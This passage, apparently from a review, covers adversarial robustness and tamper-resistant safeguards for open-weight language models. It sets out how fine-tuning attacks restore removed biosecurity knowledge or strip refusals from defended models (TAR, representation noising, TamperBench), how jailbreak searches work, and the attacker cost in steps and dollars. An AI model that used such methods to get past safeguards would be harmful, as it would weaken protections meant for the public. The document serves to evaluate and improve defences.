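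The final model had a billion parameters and took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, 12 times the computation of the previous best. It reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 78.9% and 59.6% for the earlier record holder for robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

### How much of the gap remains

RobustBench has changed little since 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* that its newest model was from 2024, and in October *Lipschitz Thinking* still named Bartoldson and colleagues' model as the best on CIFAR-10. Bunzel ranks a modified version of that model first because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. But a more suitable attack lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's accuracy.

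A stronger result exists outside the leaderboard. The largest vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained for five times as many passes as the leading model of 2023, reached 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. How much standard accuracy these models still give up depends heavily on which ordinary classifier serves as the comparison:

| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | Its accuracy | Bartoldson and colleagues, 93.68% | Wu and colleagues, 95.76% |
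|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.1 points lower | 1.0 point higher |
| Same design, as first published | 96.00% | 2.3 points lower | 0.2 points lower |
| Best on record | 99.50% | 5.8 points lower | 3.7 points lower |

The comparison in the first row is unfair to the ordinary network, so it can't show that the trade-off has disappeared. The robust transformer had a newer design, 50 million generated images and a very long training run, and the ordinary network had none of these. A fair comparison would use the same transformer, trained just as long on the same images but without an attack. Extra images improved ordinary training in the self-training experiments of 2020 and could do so here too. The last row is biased the other way, because the best ordinary classifier's score may come from a design or training method that no one has yet combined with adversarial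 training.

Bunzel compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. When both have exactly the same network design, the robust models are on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. These averages overstate the loss of the best current models because they include weak models from as early as 2018. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the average loss is 14.0 points. Bunzel also gives a larger figure that includes approximate matches, but at least one of these compares a CIFAR-100 model with what appears to be a CIFAR-10 score.

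On ImageNet, the most robust model on the leaderboard has a standard accuracy of 78.80%, 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier. The billion-parameter model of Wang, Li and colleagues is 7.1 points below that classifier and more accurate than the median ordinary classifier in Bunzel's list (82.6%). Again, no ordinary model with the same design and data is available for comparison.

The results since 2019 therefore suggest that the accuracy loss at a fixed perturbation budget has shrunk. They do not show that it has disappeared, and they cannot show whether the last few points are intrinsic. The budget also matters a great deal. These models still misclassify at least a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under a perturbation of 8 levels, and their robustness carries over only partly to other attacks. Huang and colleagues' best transformer, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, scored 73.68% under an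 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the models that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained for almost the same ℓ2 budget reached 84.86%.

### Hostile prompts to language models

A user can attack a language model without changing its weights by writing a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. Adversarial training can be adapted to defend against jailbreaks. The inner step searches for a prompt that produces a harmful answer, and the outer step trains the model to refuse it. The search is harder for text than for images because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. R2D2, a method from 2024, searches for strings of text to add to a harmful request. Continuous-attack training, from the same year, instead perturbs the numerical vectors that represent the words inside the model, which allows the same kind of gradient search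 as for images.

Training a language model against jailbreaks also pushes it toward refusing every request, unless the developer trains it to keep answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything is the counterpart of a classifier that gives every picture the same label. Tests of factual knowledge can miss this damage, since a model may be able to answer a question and still refuse to.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows how researchers now measure this cost. It evaluates several defences against six kinds of jailbreak. It tests general ability with six question-answering datasets and conversation with MT-Bench, where another language model grades the replies. To measure excessive refusal, it counts how often a model complies with 1,000 everyday instructions and with 50 prompts from XSTest, a test built around harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

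Small differences on such tests mean little, because with 50 prompts each refusal changes the compliance rate by 2 points, and a model that complies 90% of the time has a sampling error of about 4 points. The evaluation also identifies refusals by keyword, so an evasive reply without the usual phrases counts as compliance. There is no agreed measure for the size of a change to a prompt, so two defences tested against different jailbreaks have not faced the same attack budget. A smaller capability loss for one defence may only reflect a weaker attack. The fixed budget on CIFAR-10 largely avoids this problem.

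## 2023 to 2025: adversarial training moves from inputs to weights

Training a language model to resist hostile prompts does little to protect it from an attacker who can change its weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested R2D2, which trains a model against strings of text added to prompts, jailbreaks succeeded 25% of the time on the released model and 78% of the time after fine-tuning attacks. To protect an open-weight model, a developer has to prepare it for fine-tuning attacks.

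In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022, presented at a conference in 2023), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues tried to make a released model no more useful for a harmful task than an untrained one. Their method uses an inner loop that fine-tunes the model on the harmful task, as an attacker would, and an outer loop that adjusts the starting weights so that this fine-tuning works badly while the model stays good at a task the developer wants. They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies without gendered pronouns. The aim was to let the model identify each person's profession but block it from learning to identify their gender. After the defence, an attacker who fine-tuned the model identified gender about as well as one who started from random weights. The attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps, although simulating 16 was enough for the defence.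 An older method, which removed the gender information without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker fine-tuned. The protected model still identified professions well, but Henderson and colleagues left open whether it could learn other harmless tasks as easily as before.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, did without simulated attacks, which they considered too expensive for large models. Their training loss has three parts:

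$$L=\ell_{\text{harmless}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first part preserves performance on harmless text. The second pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise, to leave less information for later fine-tuning to reuse. The third makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, one fine-tuning attack raised a harmfulness score to 0.74 without the defence and to 0.12 with it. MMLU accuracy fell from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the undefended one did. The defence reduced capability very little, but stronger fine-tuning defeated it, and so did training on harmful questions from a different dataset.

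### Small weight changes and whole fine-tuning runs

The most literal way to carry adversarial training over to weights is to replace the change to an input with a change to the weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta)$$

Here δ is the attacker's change to the weights and ρ is the limit on its size. *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that, for unlearning, this is the same problem as sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique for finding weights where the loss is low and changes little when the weights shift slightly in any direction.

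Fine-tuning, by contrast, can take hundreds of steps, each chosen to help the attacker, with no limit on how far the weights move. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), defences inspired by sharpness-aware minimisation brought only marginal gains against stronger attacks. TAR instead simulates whole fine-tuning runs, as Henderson and colleagues did, but on a model with eight billion parameters.

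### How TAR trains a model

The first of TAR's two phases adds an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. To remove hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call random mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word). Training then pushes the model's activations on hazardous text to line up with these vectors, which scrambles the information the activations carried. The developer also trains the model on harmless text at the same time to preserve its other abilities.

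The second phase is adversarial training. In the biosecurity experiments, it consisted of 750 updates, each with four steps:

1. Choose one of six simulated attacks and fine-tune the model with it for 64 steps.
2. At intervals during the attack, measure the safety loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on.
3. Return to the weights from before the attack and measure the retain loss on harmless text.
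4. Change those weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

A single run can simulate many attacks of different lengths if the safety loss is measured at several points. This saves a lot of computation, but the simulated attacks are not independent of one another.

The retain loss also has two parts:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

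L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss. The second term compares the model's internal activations, h_θ(x), with those of a reference copy from before the adversarial phase, and penalises differences even when the output is the same.

### The first-order shortcut

The fourth step is harder than it looks. The safety loss depends on the attacked weights, θ′, but the developer can change only the starting weights, θ. An exact gradient has to account for the way a change in θ would alter every later step of the attack. If the attack is plain gradient descent with step size η, the chain rule gives

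$$\nabla_\theta\,L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')=J^{\top}\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta'),\qquad J=(I-\eta H_{63})\cdots(I-\eta H_1)(I-\eta H_0),$$

where ∇L_TR(θ′) on the right is the gradient with respect to the attacked weights. H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step *t*, which describes its curvature.

Computing this exactly for a large language model may not be feasible, so TAR replaces J with the identity matrix. It treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, computes the gradient at the end of the attack and applies it at the start. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, which trains models to learn new tasks quickly. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes it in the same terms. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), the shortcut, which leaves out second derivatives, barely affected accuracy on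 an image task and made the computation about 33% faster. But TAR uses it for the opposite purpose, to make learning harder.

The first-order gradient treats any change the developer makes to the starting weights as permanent, even though the attack may undo most of it. Suppose a model has a single weight and the attacker's loss is a parabola with curvature *h*. Each attack step then multiplies the weight's distance from the attacker's optimum by 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate. If η*h* is 0.01, about 53% of the developer's change survives 64 steps. If η*h* is 0.1, only 0.1% survives. The developer may therefore spend effort on changes that an attacker would quickly undo.

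*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives a limit on this error for a closely related defence. If the real attack takes T_test steps, the simulated one takes T_train steps (no more than T_test) and η is small, the relative error in the gradient is at most

$$\eta\,\big[M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big]+O(\eta^2).$$

M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G limits the ratio of their gradients. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, but the first remains even when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, because it comes from ignoring the curvature. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, which could be much smaller.

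TAR's results fit the prediction that simulating longer attacks during training makes a model more resistant. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps and then ran real attacks of 1,000 steps. With longer simulations, which take more computation, the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall.

### Why entropy worked better than negated cross-entropy

An attacker who fine-tunes a language model lowers its cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The obvious safety loss is the negative of the cross-entropy, log *p*, because the developer raises the cross-entropy by minimizing it. Henderson and colleagues used this loss, but it caused two problems in larger language models.

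First, cross-entropy grows without bound as *p* approaches zero, so training can diverge. Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss to prevent this. Second, even with the cap, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high at the start of the attack, which did not slow the attacker's later learning. The loss fell almost at once and stayed low for the remaining steps.

TAR instead maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the attack:

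$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. If the predictions are still uniform after fine-tuning, the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.76, whatever the correct token is.

A choice between two tokens shows the difference between the losses. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1% has a cross-entropy of 4.6 and an entropy of 0.06. A model that gives both tokens 50% has a lower cross-entropy, 0.69, but the highest possible entropy. The first model therefore scores better on negated cross-entropy, although its confident wrong answers reveal which token is correct. Henderson and colleagues had noticed this problem in their two-class task, where a model could raise the loss by swapping the labels, and they corrected the outputs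 to prevent it. Such hidden information may also explain why attackers recovered so quickly against language models trained with negated cross-entropy, but the evidence for preferring entropy comes from experiments.

By the end of training with the entropy loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps. The resistance also outlasted the simulated length in one real attack of 1,000 steps, where the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7. The same attack restored the hazardous knowledge in fewer than 20 steps on a model protected by LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a long attack on the TAR model with the training data in different orders, the resistance was consistent for about 500 steps and varied after that.

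They also adapted the self-destructing method to Llama-3-8B, using the capped loss. In biosecurity, its retain accuracy was 49.1% and its forget accuracy after attacks averaged 50.6%. TAR did better on both, with 54.7% and 35.2%. An adaptation of SOPHON, a related method for image models, had a retain accuracy of 27.2%, barely above guessing.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

The table shows TAR's results in each hazard domain. The retain test is MMLU without the subjects related to that domain, and the forget test is the matching part of WMDP.

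| Domain | Retain, no safeguard | Retain, TAR | Forget, no safeguard | Forget, TAR before attacks | Forget, TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Retain accuracy fell by 12.6, 11.7 and 7.5 points, an average of 10.6. The four ordinary unlearning methods in the same comparison lost at most 2.3 points, but their protection did not last. In biosecurity, their forget accuracy after attacks averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

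The retain test leaves out the subjects most closely related to the hazardous knowledge, so removing that knowledge should explain little of TAR's loss. Most of the lost points must come from damage to knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

The post-attack scores are averages over 26 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other domains. Most attacks left the score near chance, but some recovered more capability. A real attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result, so the average overstates the protection. AutoAttack's worst-case scoring avoids this problem for images. Hossain and colleagues later tuned each attack to each model and found at least one that worked against every model they tested, including a TAR model.

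Protection also depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. An earlier version of TAR was weak against one kind of attack that its training had left out. Forget accuracy after that attack was 58.7%. Adding a short version of the attack to the simulations reduced this to 29.7% and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore fix a weakness they discover, but only in later releases.

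When an attack on a TAR model failed to recover the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also did badly on the retain test. The released model's retain accuracy does not capture this drawback, which the ordinary unlearning methods did not have in preliminary experiments. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage acceptable because it affects the attacker, but it could also affect a harmless user whose training data happen to include some hazardous text. Fine-tuning on economics texts did not cause this damage.

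### Where the loss of ability arises

Two further experiments in biosecurity help show where the capability loss comes from. One removes each phase of TAR in turn, and the other varies λ_TR, the weight on the safety loss, while keeping the weight on the retain loss at 1. The table combines their results.

| Version | Retain | Forget, before attacks | Forget, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
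| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both phases, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Both phases, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard, random mapping, lowered retain accuracy by 7.6 points on its own, more than half of the final 12.6-point loss, and gave very little tamper resistance. RMU removed almost as much hazardous knowledge but lowered retain accuracy by only 1.5 points, so much of the loss from random mapping was specific to that method. Starting TAR from RMU might have reduced the loss, but this experiment did not test the combination.

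The second phase can raise or lower retain accuracy, depending on λ_TR. With λ_TR at 1, the complete method's retain accuracy was 2.8 points higher than that of the initial safeguard alone. The retain loss in the second phase seems to have repaired some of the damage from the first. With λ_TR at 4, the second phase lowered retain accuracy by a further 5.0 points.

Adversarial training without the initial safeguard resisted attacks about as well as the complete method and retained 7.8 points more capability. But the released model still scored 47.3% on the forget test before any attack, and fine-tuning attacks lowered that score. This is probably because the safety loss applies only after some simulated fine-tuning, so it has little direct effect on the model as released. Adversarial training for images covers unmodified inputs automatically, but TAR needs a separate phase to protect the unattacked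 model.

The weight λ_TR plays much the same role as 1/λ in TRADES, and raising it has similarly diminishing returns. Going from no safeguard to the complete method with λ_TR at 1 lowered retain accuracy by 4.8 points and forget accuracy after attacks by 30.6 points. Raising the weight to 4 lowered retain accuracy by another 7.8 points and forget accuracy by only 4.7. That 4.7-point drop was almost a third of the remaining score above chance, but the tradeoff was still much worse than in the first step.

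Tamirisa and colleagues compare this balance to the trade-off between robustness and performance in vision models. The two are similar, but these experiments show only that this particular method reduces capability. They do not identify a conflict between, for example, knowing law and resisting fine-tuning on biology that would be like the conflicts in the theorems about images.

### The version that protects refusals

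TAR can also protect a model's refusals instead of removing knowledge. To do this, Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the entropy loss with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model to give harmful replies, and the developer then adjusts the starting weights so that the model still favours refusal after the attack.

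The next table compares three versions of Llama-3-8B. Representation rerouting is a defence against jailbreaks that pushes the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original directions. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, which uses a scale of 1 to 10.

| Safeguard | Conversation score | Jailbreak success before tampering | Jailbreak success after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
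| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Representation rerouting | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 and reduced jailbreak success after tampering by only 8.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a small gain in protection. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the model's ability is largely intact because 6.3 is still above the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models. TAR also more than doubled jailbreak success on the released model, before any tampering.

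A later defence of refusals, PATCHER, makes longer simulated attacks affordable. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* describes how it fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses that change for 1,000 defence updates, which minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

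where L_safe is low when the model gives safe replies. TAR would run a new attack for every update. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning attacks left 18.2% of harmful requests in one test successful, compared with 56.0% after ordinary safety training. PATCHER took 2.25 hours instead of 1.

The weight α again sets the balance between the attacked model and the released one. Resistance improved as α rose, but at α = 1, with no weight on the released model, training could become unstable and leave the model incoherent. The main experiments used α = 0.5 and measured usefulness by accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning. That accuracy shows that the model could still learn, but it doesn't measure how much general ability the model had lost before release.

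## 2024 to 2026: independent tests of the price and the protection

TAR's developers measured its capability loss and tamper resistance themselves. Other researchers have since retested TAR and similar defences with their own attacks and capability tests. They usually found less protection than the original papers reported, and sometimes a larger capability loss.

### TAR's corrections

Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR in August 2024 and described it as resistant to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first posted in December 2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model. It ran each attack five times with the original code and settings, changing only the random order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks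 failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on the biosecurity test to about 45%. All three results fell within the range of the new runs. But for every attack, the highest score in the five runs was above 60%, compared with about 71% for the model without a safeguard.

This spread matters because an attacker can repeat a failed attempt. If each run succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose *q* is 20%, successful runs score 65% and failed runs stay at 25%. The average score is then 33%, which looks like strong protection, but an attacker who makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

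Tamirisa and colleagues found that a software fault had hidden the variation. A data-loading library was replacing their chosen random seeds with a default one, so their test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in training. After fixing the fault, they confirmed that resistance varied at 1,000 steps, and in their revised paper they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands. TAR's average biosecurity score of 35.2% after attacks comes from this revised version, for which they ran every attack with three random orders.

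Tamirisa and colleagues also corrected an error in their training data, having found it independently, according to Qi and colleagues. The text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology the model was supposed to forget. The first released model scored near chance on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format. The corrected model stayed near chance in both formats.

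Even so, the corrected model had not lost the knowledge, since its score largely recovered after fine-tuning on text that should not have contained hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making an attacker's training go wrong and damage the model. That would explain why failed attacks on TAR models also lowered scores on knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

Representation noising did no better. In two of the three settings that Qi and colleagues took from the original paper, the defended model in the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as an undefended Llama 2 after the same attack. They also found that about 75% of the original test examples were in the data used to train the defence and to attack it.

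### Abilities that MMLU did not measure

Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities than the original paper covered. They tried two versions of each prompt and reported the better result. The table compares Llama-3-8B with the corrected TAR model.

| Test | No safeguard | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4% | 4.2% |
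| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, 1 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 |

MMLU showed by far the least damage to knowledge and reasoning, probably because the evaluation only checked which of four answer letters the model rated most probable. The mathematics and programming tests require the model to write out a solution, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. A model that often writes nonsense can still rank four letters fairly well.

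The damage extended to harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. Cleaning the training data had fixed the weakness that the chat format exposed, but it also made the model's answers about basic biology much less fluent.

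TAR also weakened the model's existing refusals. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 22.2% to 32.2% on one test and from 4.3% to 18.8% on another. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training partly undid the model's earlier refusal training.

### TamperBench

Retesting one or two defences at a time doesn't show how they compare, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same attacks on many models. They began with 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B to which the teams that proposed the defences had already applied them. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering, some of which imitated a developer with harmless aims.

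For every pairing of a model with an attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. A language model then graded the tampered model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to replies that complied in specific and convincing detail. With *H* for this harmfulness score and *U* for the score on MMLU-Pro, the worst case for a released model θ is

$$H_{\max}(\theta)=\max_{a,\,s}\,H\big(a_s(\theta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U\big(a_s(\theta)\big)\ge 0.9\,U(\theta),$$

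where *a* is the kind of attack and *s* its settings. The condition excludes any attack that costs the model more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without it, the search can pick models that comply with every request but are no longer able to help. One unrestricted attack reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.88 without an added defence and 0.12 lower with TAR. TAR also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering.

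Part of that fall came from the format of the replies. In 22% of them, the TAR model failed to give the letter of an answer, often writing out the text of an option instead. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to this, although regrading the replies by content raised the score by only 6 points, to 24%. Either way, most of the loss came from wrong answers. Guessing yields little more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, since most questions have ten options. Even after regrading, the model had lost more than half of its original score above chance. In biosecurity, TAR lost about 30% of its above-chance score on MMLU.

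The small gain in safety may partly reflect the loss of ability, because a less capable model writes less specific and convincing replies to harmful requests. TAR looked better on average than in the worst case. Another grader put its average harmfulness over the malicious attacks at 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. That average is relevant to an attacker who can make only one or two attempts, while one who can try many attacks will get closer to the worst case. TamperBench also tests refusals, whereas TAR's stronger results were for removing knowledge, so the two sets of figures do not directly contradict each other.

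### Defences retrained with default and tuned settings

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models with eight billion parameters, using the settings from the original papers. Two defences severely damaged the Llama models: CTRL, which curates safety-training data, and T-Vaccine, which trains a model to withstand disturbances in selected layers. MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing. Harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

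CTRL's curation probably did not cause this loss. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same mixture of data without the curation, it scored 0.03 on MMLU-Pro, so the data or the training settings were enough to ruin the model. The T-Vaccine paper had measured the model's usefulness only after further fine-tuning on a particular task, a test that could easily miss damage to the model as released.

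Four other defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Poorly chosen settings might explain some of these results, so Hossain and colleagues searched for better ones for Booster and a version of TAR. They chose the settings that left each model least harmful after a deliberately weakened attack. In five of the six combinations of defence and model, the tuned version also lost less ability than the default one. Tuning reduced Booster's MMLU-Pro loss on one Llama model from 14 points to 8, and TAR's loss on another from 13 to 7.

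The search was not designed to preserve ability, so the smaller losses were a by-product. Nearly half of the loss in those two examples came from the default settings and was not necessary for protection. Tuning also helped against the weakened attack. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster reduced harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, however, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher for every version, tuned or not, so the tuned defences preserved more ability but would have done little to stop a determined attacker.

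### How quickly removed knowledge returns

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much work an attacker had to do, which a harmfulness score does not show. They counted the fine-tuning steps needed to raise a model's biosecurity score above 60%. They mainly studied a new defence, spectral deformation, but also tested nine earlier methods that alter a finished model. One was representation noising, which Rosati had helped to invent.

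They attacked each model with five training settings and repeated each attack with three random seeds. The table gives the average recovery time at each model's fastest setting. All the models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B. ELM and NPO are ordinary unlearning methods, and NPO-SAM adds sharpness-aware minimisation to NPO.

| Method | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 48.2% | 10 |
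| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 23 |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |

TAR lasted the longest of the nine, so its adversarial training had some effect. But the unprotected model started much closer to 60%, so some of TAR's extra steps only made up that difference. Preparing NPO for small weight changes added only three steps, in line with the marginal gains reported for other defences of that kind.

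At one of the five settings, TAR's score had reached only 30.7% when the runs ended after about 510 steps, and six of the other eight methods had not reached 60% either. A developer who tested only that setting would have concluded that TAR's safeguard was almost intact. At the other four, its score passed 60% within about 130 steps on average.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps in an experiment with a small model cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that rate, recovering the knowledge from the TAR model would cost a dollar or two. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the price of a step varies with the model and the amount of text in each step. Steps cost more on larger models, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model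 size. In a small trial by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with eight billion.

### The price of each point of protection

These tests change the apparent trade-off even where the capability loss stays the same. Write A₀ and R₀ for the ability and robustness of the undefended model, and A and R for those of the defended one. The average price of protection is then

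$$\frac{A_0-A}{R-R_0}.$$

A weak attack makes the protection, R, look larger than it is and leaves the accuracy loss, A, unchanged, so the defence seems to lose less accuracy per point of protection. In biosecurity, TAR lowered retain accuracy by 12.6 points and kept forget accuracy, averaged over all attacks, 35.3 points below the undefended model's. That is a loss of about 0.36 points of retain accuracy per point of protection. If an attacker can raise forget accuracy to 60%, the protection shrinks to at most 10.5 points and the loss per point rises to at least 1.2. Qi and colleagues reached that level with attacks of 1,000 steps, twice the usual length in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, so the higher figure applies to an attacker who trains for longer.

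Of the 28 attacks in the original TAR paper, 20 were variations of one approach on one dataset, and only two were of the most effective kind. An average over all 28 therefore gave the most effective attacks very little weight.

Some image defences had also seemed to avoid the trade-off until tests with AutoAttack showed that they were less robust than reported. Qi and colleagues draw this parallel and hope that work on open-weight models will not repeat the long series of broken image defences, but there are signs that it already has. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best result outside testers had confirmed was several hundred.

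The problem is harder to fix for model weights, because there is no agreed limit on what an attacker can do to a downloaded model. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four defences of this type, mostly for image models, had overfitted to the simulated attacker used in their training. Attackers also do not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that other well-known methods raised attack success on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

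Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, and compare them to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 safe has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts, but a buyer knows what protection the extra steel provides.

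## 2024 to 2026: can a model resist harmful fine-tuning and still learn harmless tasks?

A safeguard could slow attackers simply by making a model bad at learning anything. Since 2024, researchers have looked for defences that slow harmful training without slowing harmless training, and some have begun to work out mathematically how selective such a defence can be.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

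In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) listed four conditions for a successful defence and called a model that meets them immunized. M is the undefended model, M* is the defended one, and a subscript gives the number of fine-tuning steps. The function f measures a model's harmfulness, g measures its ability, and φ is the highest harmfulness the defender will accept.

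- *Resistance*: harmful training does not raise f(M*ₜ) above φ. Strong resistance requires this for any number of steps, and weak resistance only for as many steps as the attacker can afford.
- *Stability*: before any fine-tuning, the defended model is about as able as the undefended one, so that g(M*₀) ≈ g(M₀).
- *Generalization*: the defence also works against harmful examples that the defender did not use to build it. These may concern the same kind of harm or, in a harder test, a different kind.
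- *Trainability*: on a new harmless task, the defended model reaches about the same score as the undefended one in about the same number of steps.

The last condition has two parts, one for the score and one for the speed:

$$g(M^{*}_{t_1})\approx g(M_{t_2}),\qquad |t_1-t_2|\le\epsilon,$$

where ϵ is a small tolerance in steps, not a perturbation budget. Stability is another name for a low capability loss, and trainability is another name for benign fine-tunability. Weak resistance means a long recovery time. If enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues hold, weak resistance is the only kind available.

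Rosati, Wehner and colleagues made trainability optional, because a model that cannot learn anything new is still safe from attackers. But they warned that if a model could not be trained, many people with harmless aims would want to undo the defence. Attackers could then use whatever methods those people published.

Some of the conditions are easy to meet if the others are ignored. An undefended model is fully stable and trainable, and a model overwritten with noise has no capabilities for an attacker to use. Resistance and trainability are the hardest to achieve together, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning both consist of gradient steps on new text.

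### Measurements of benign fine-tuning

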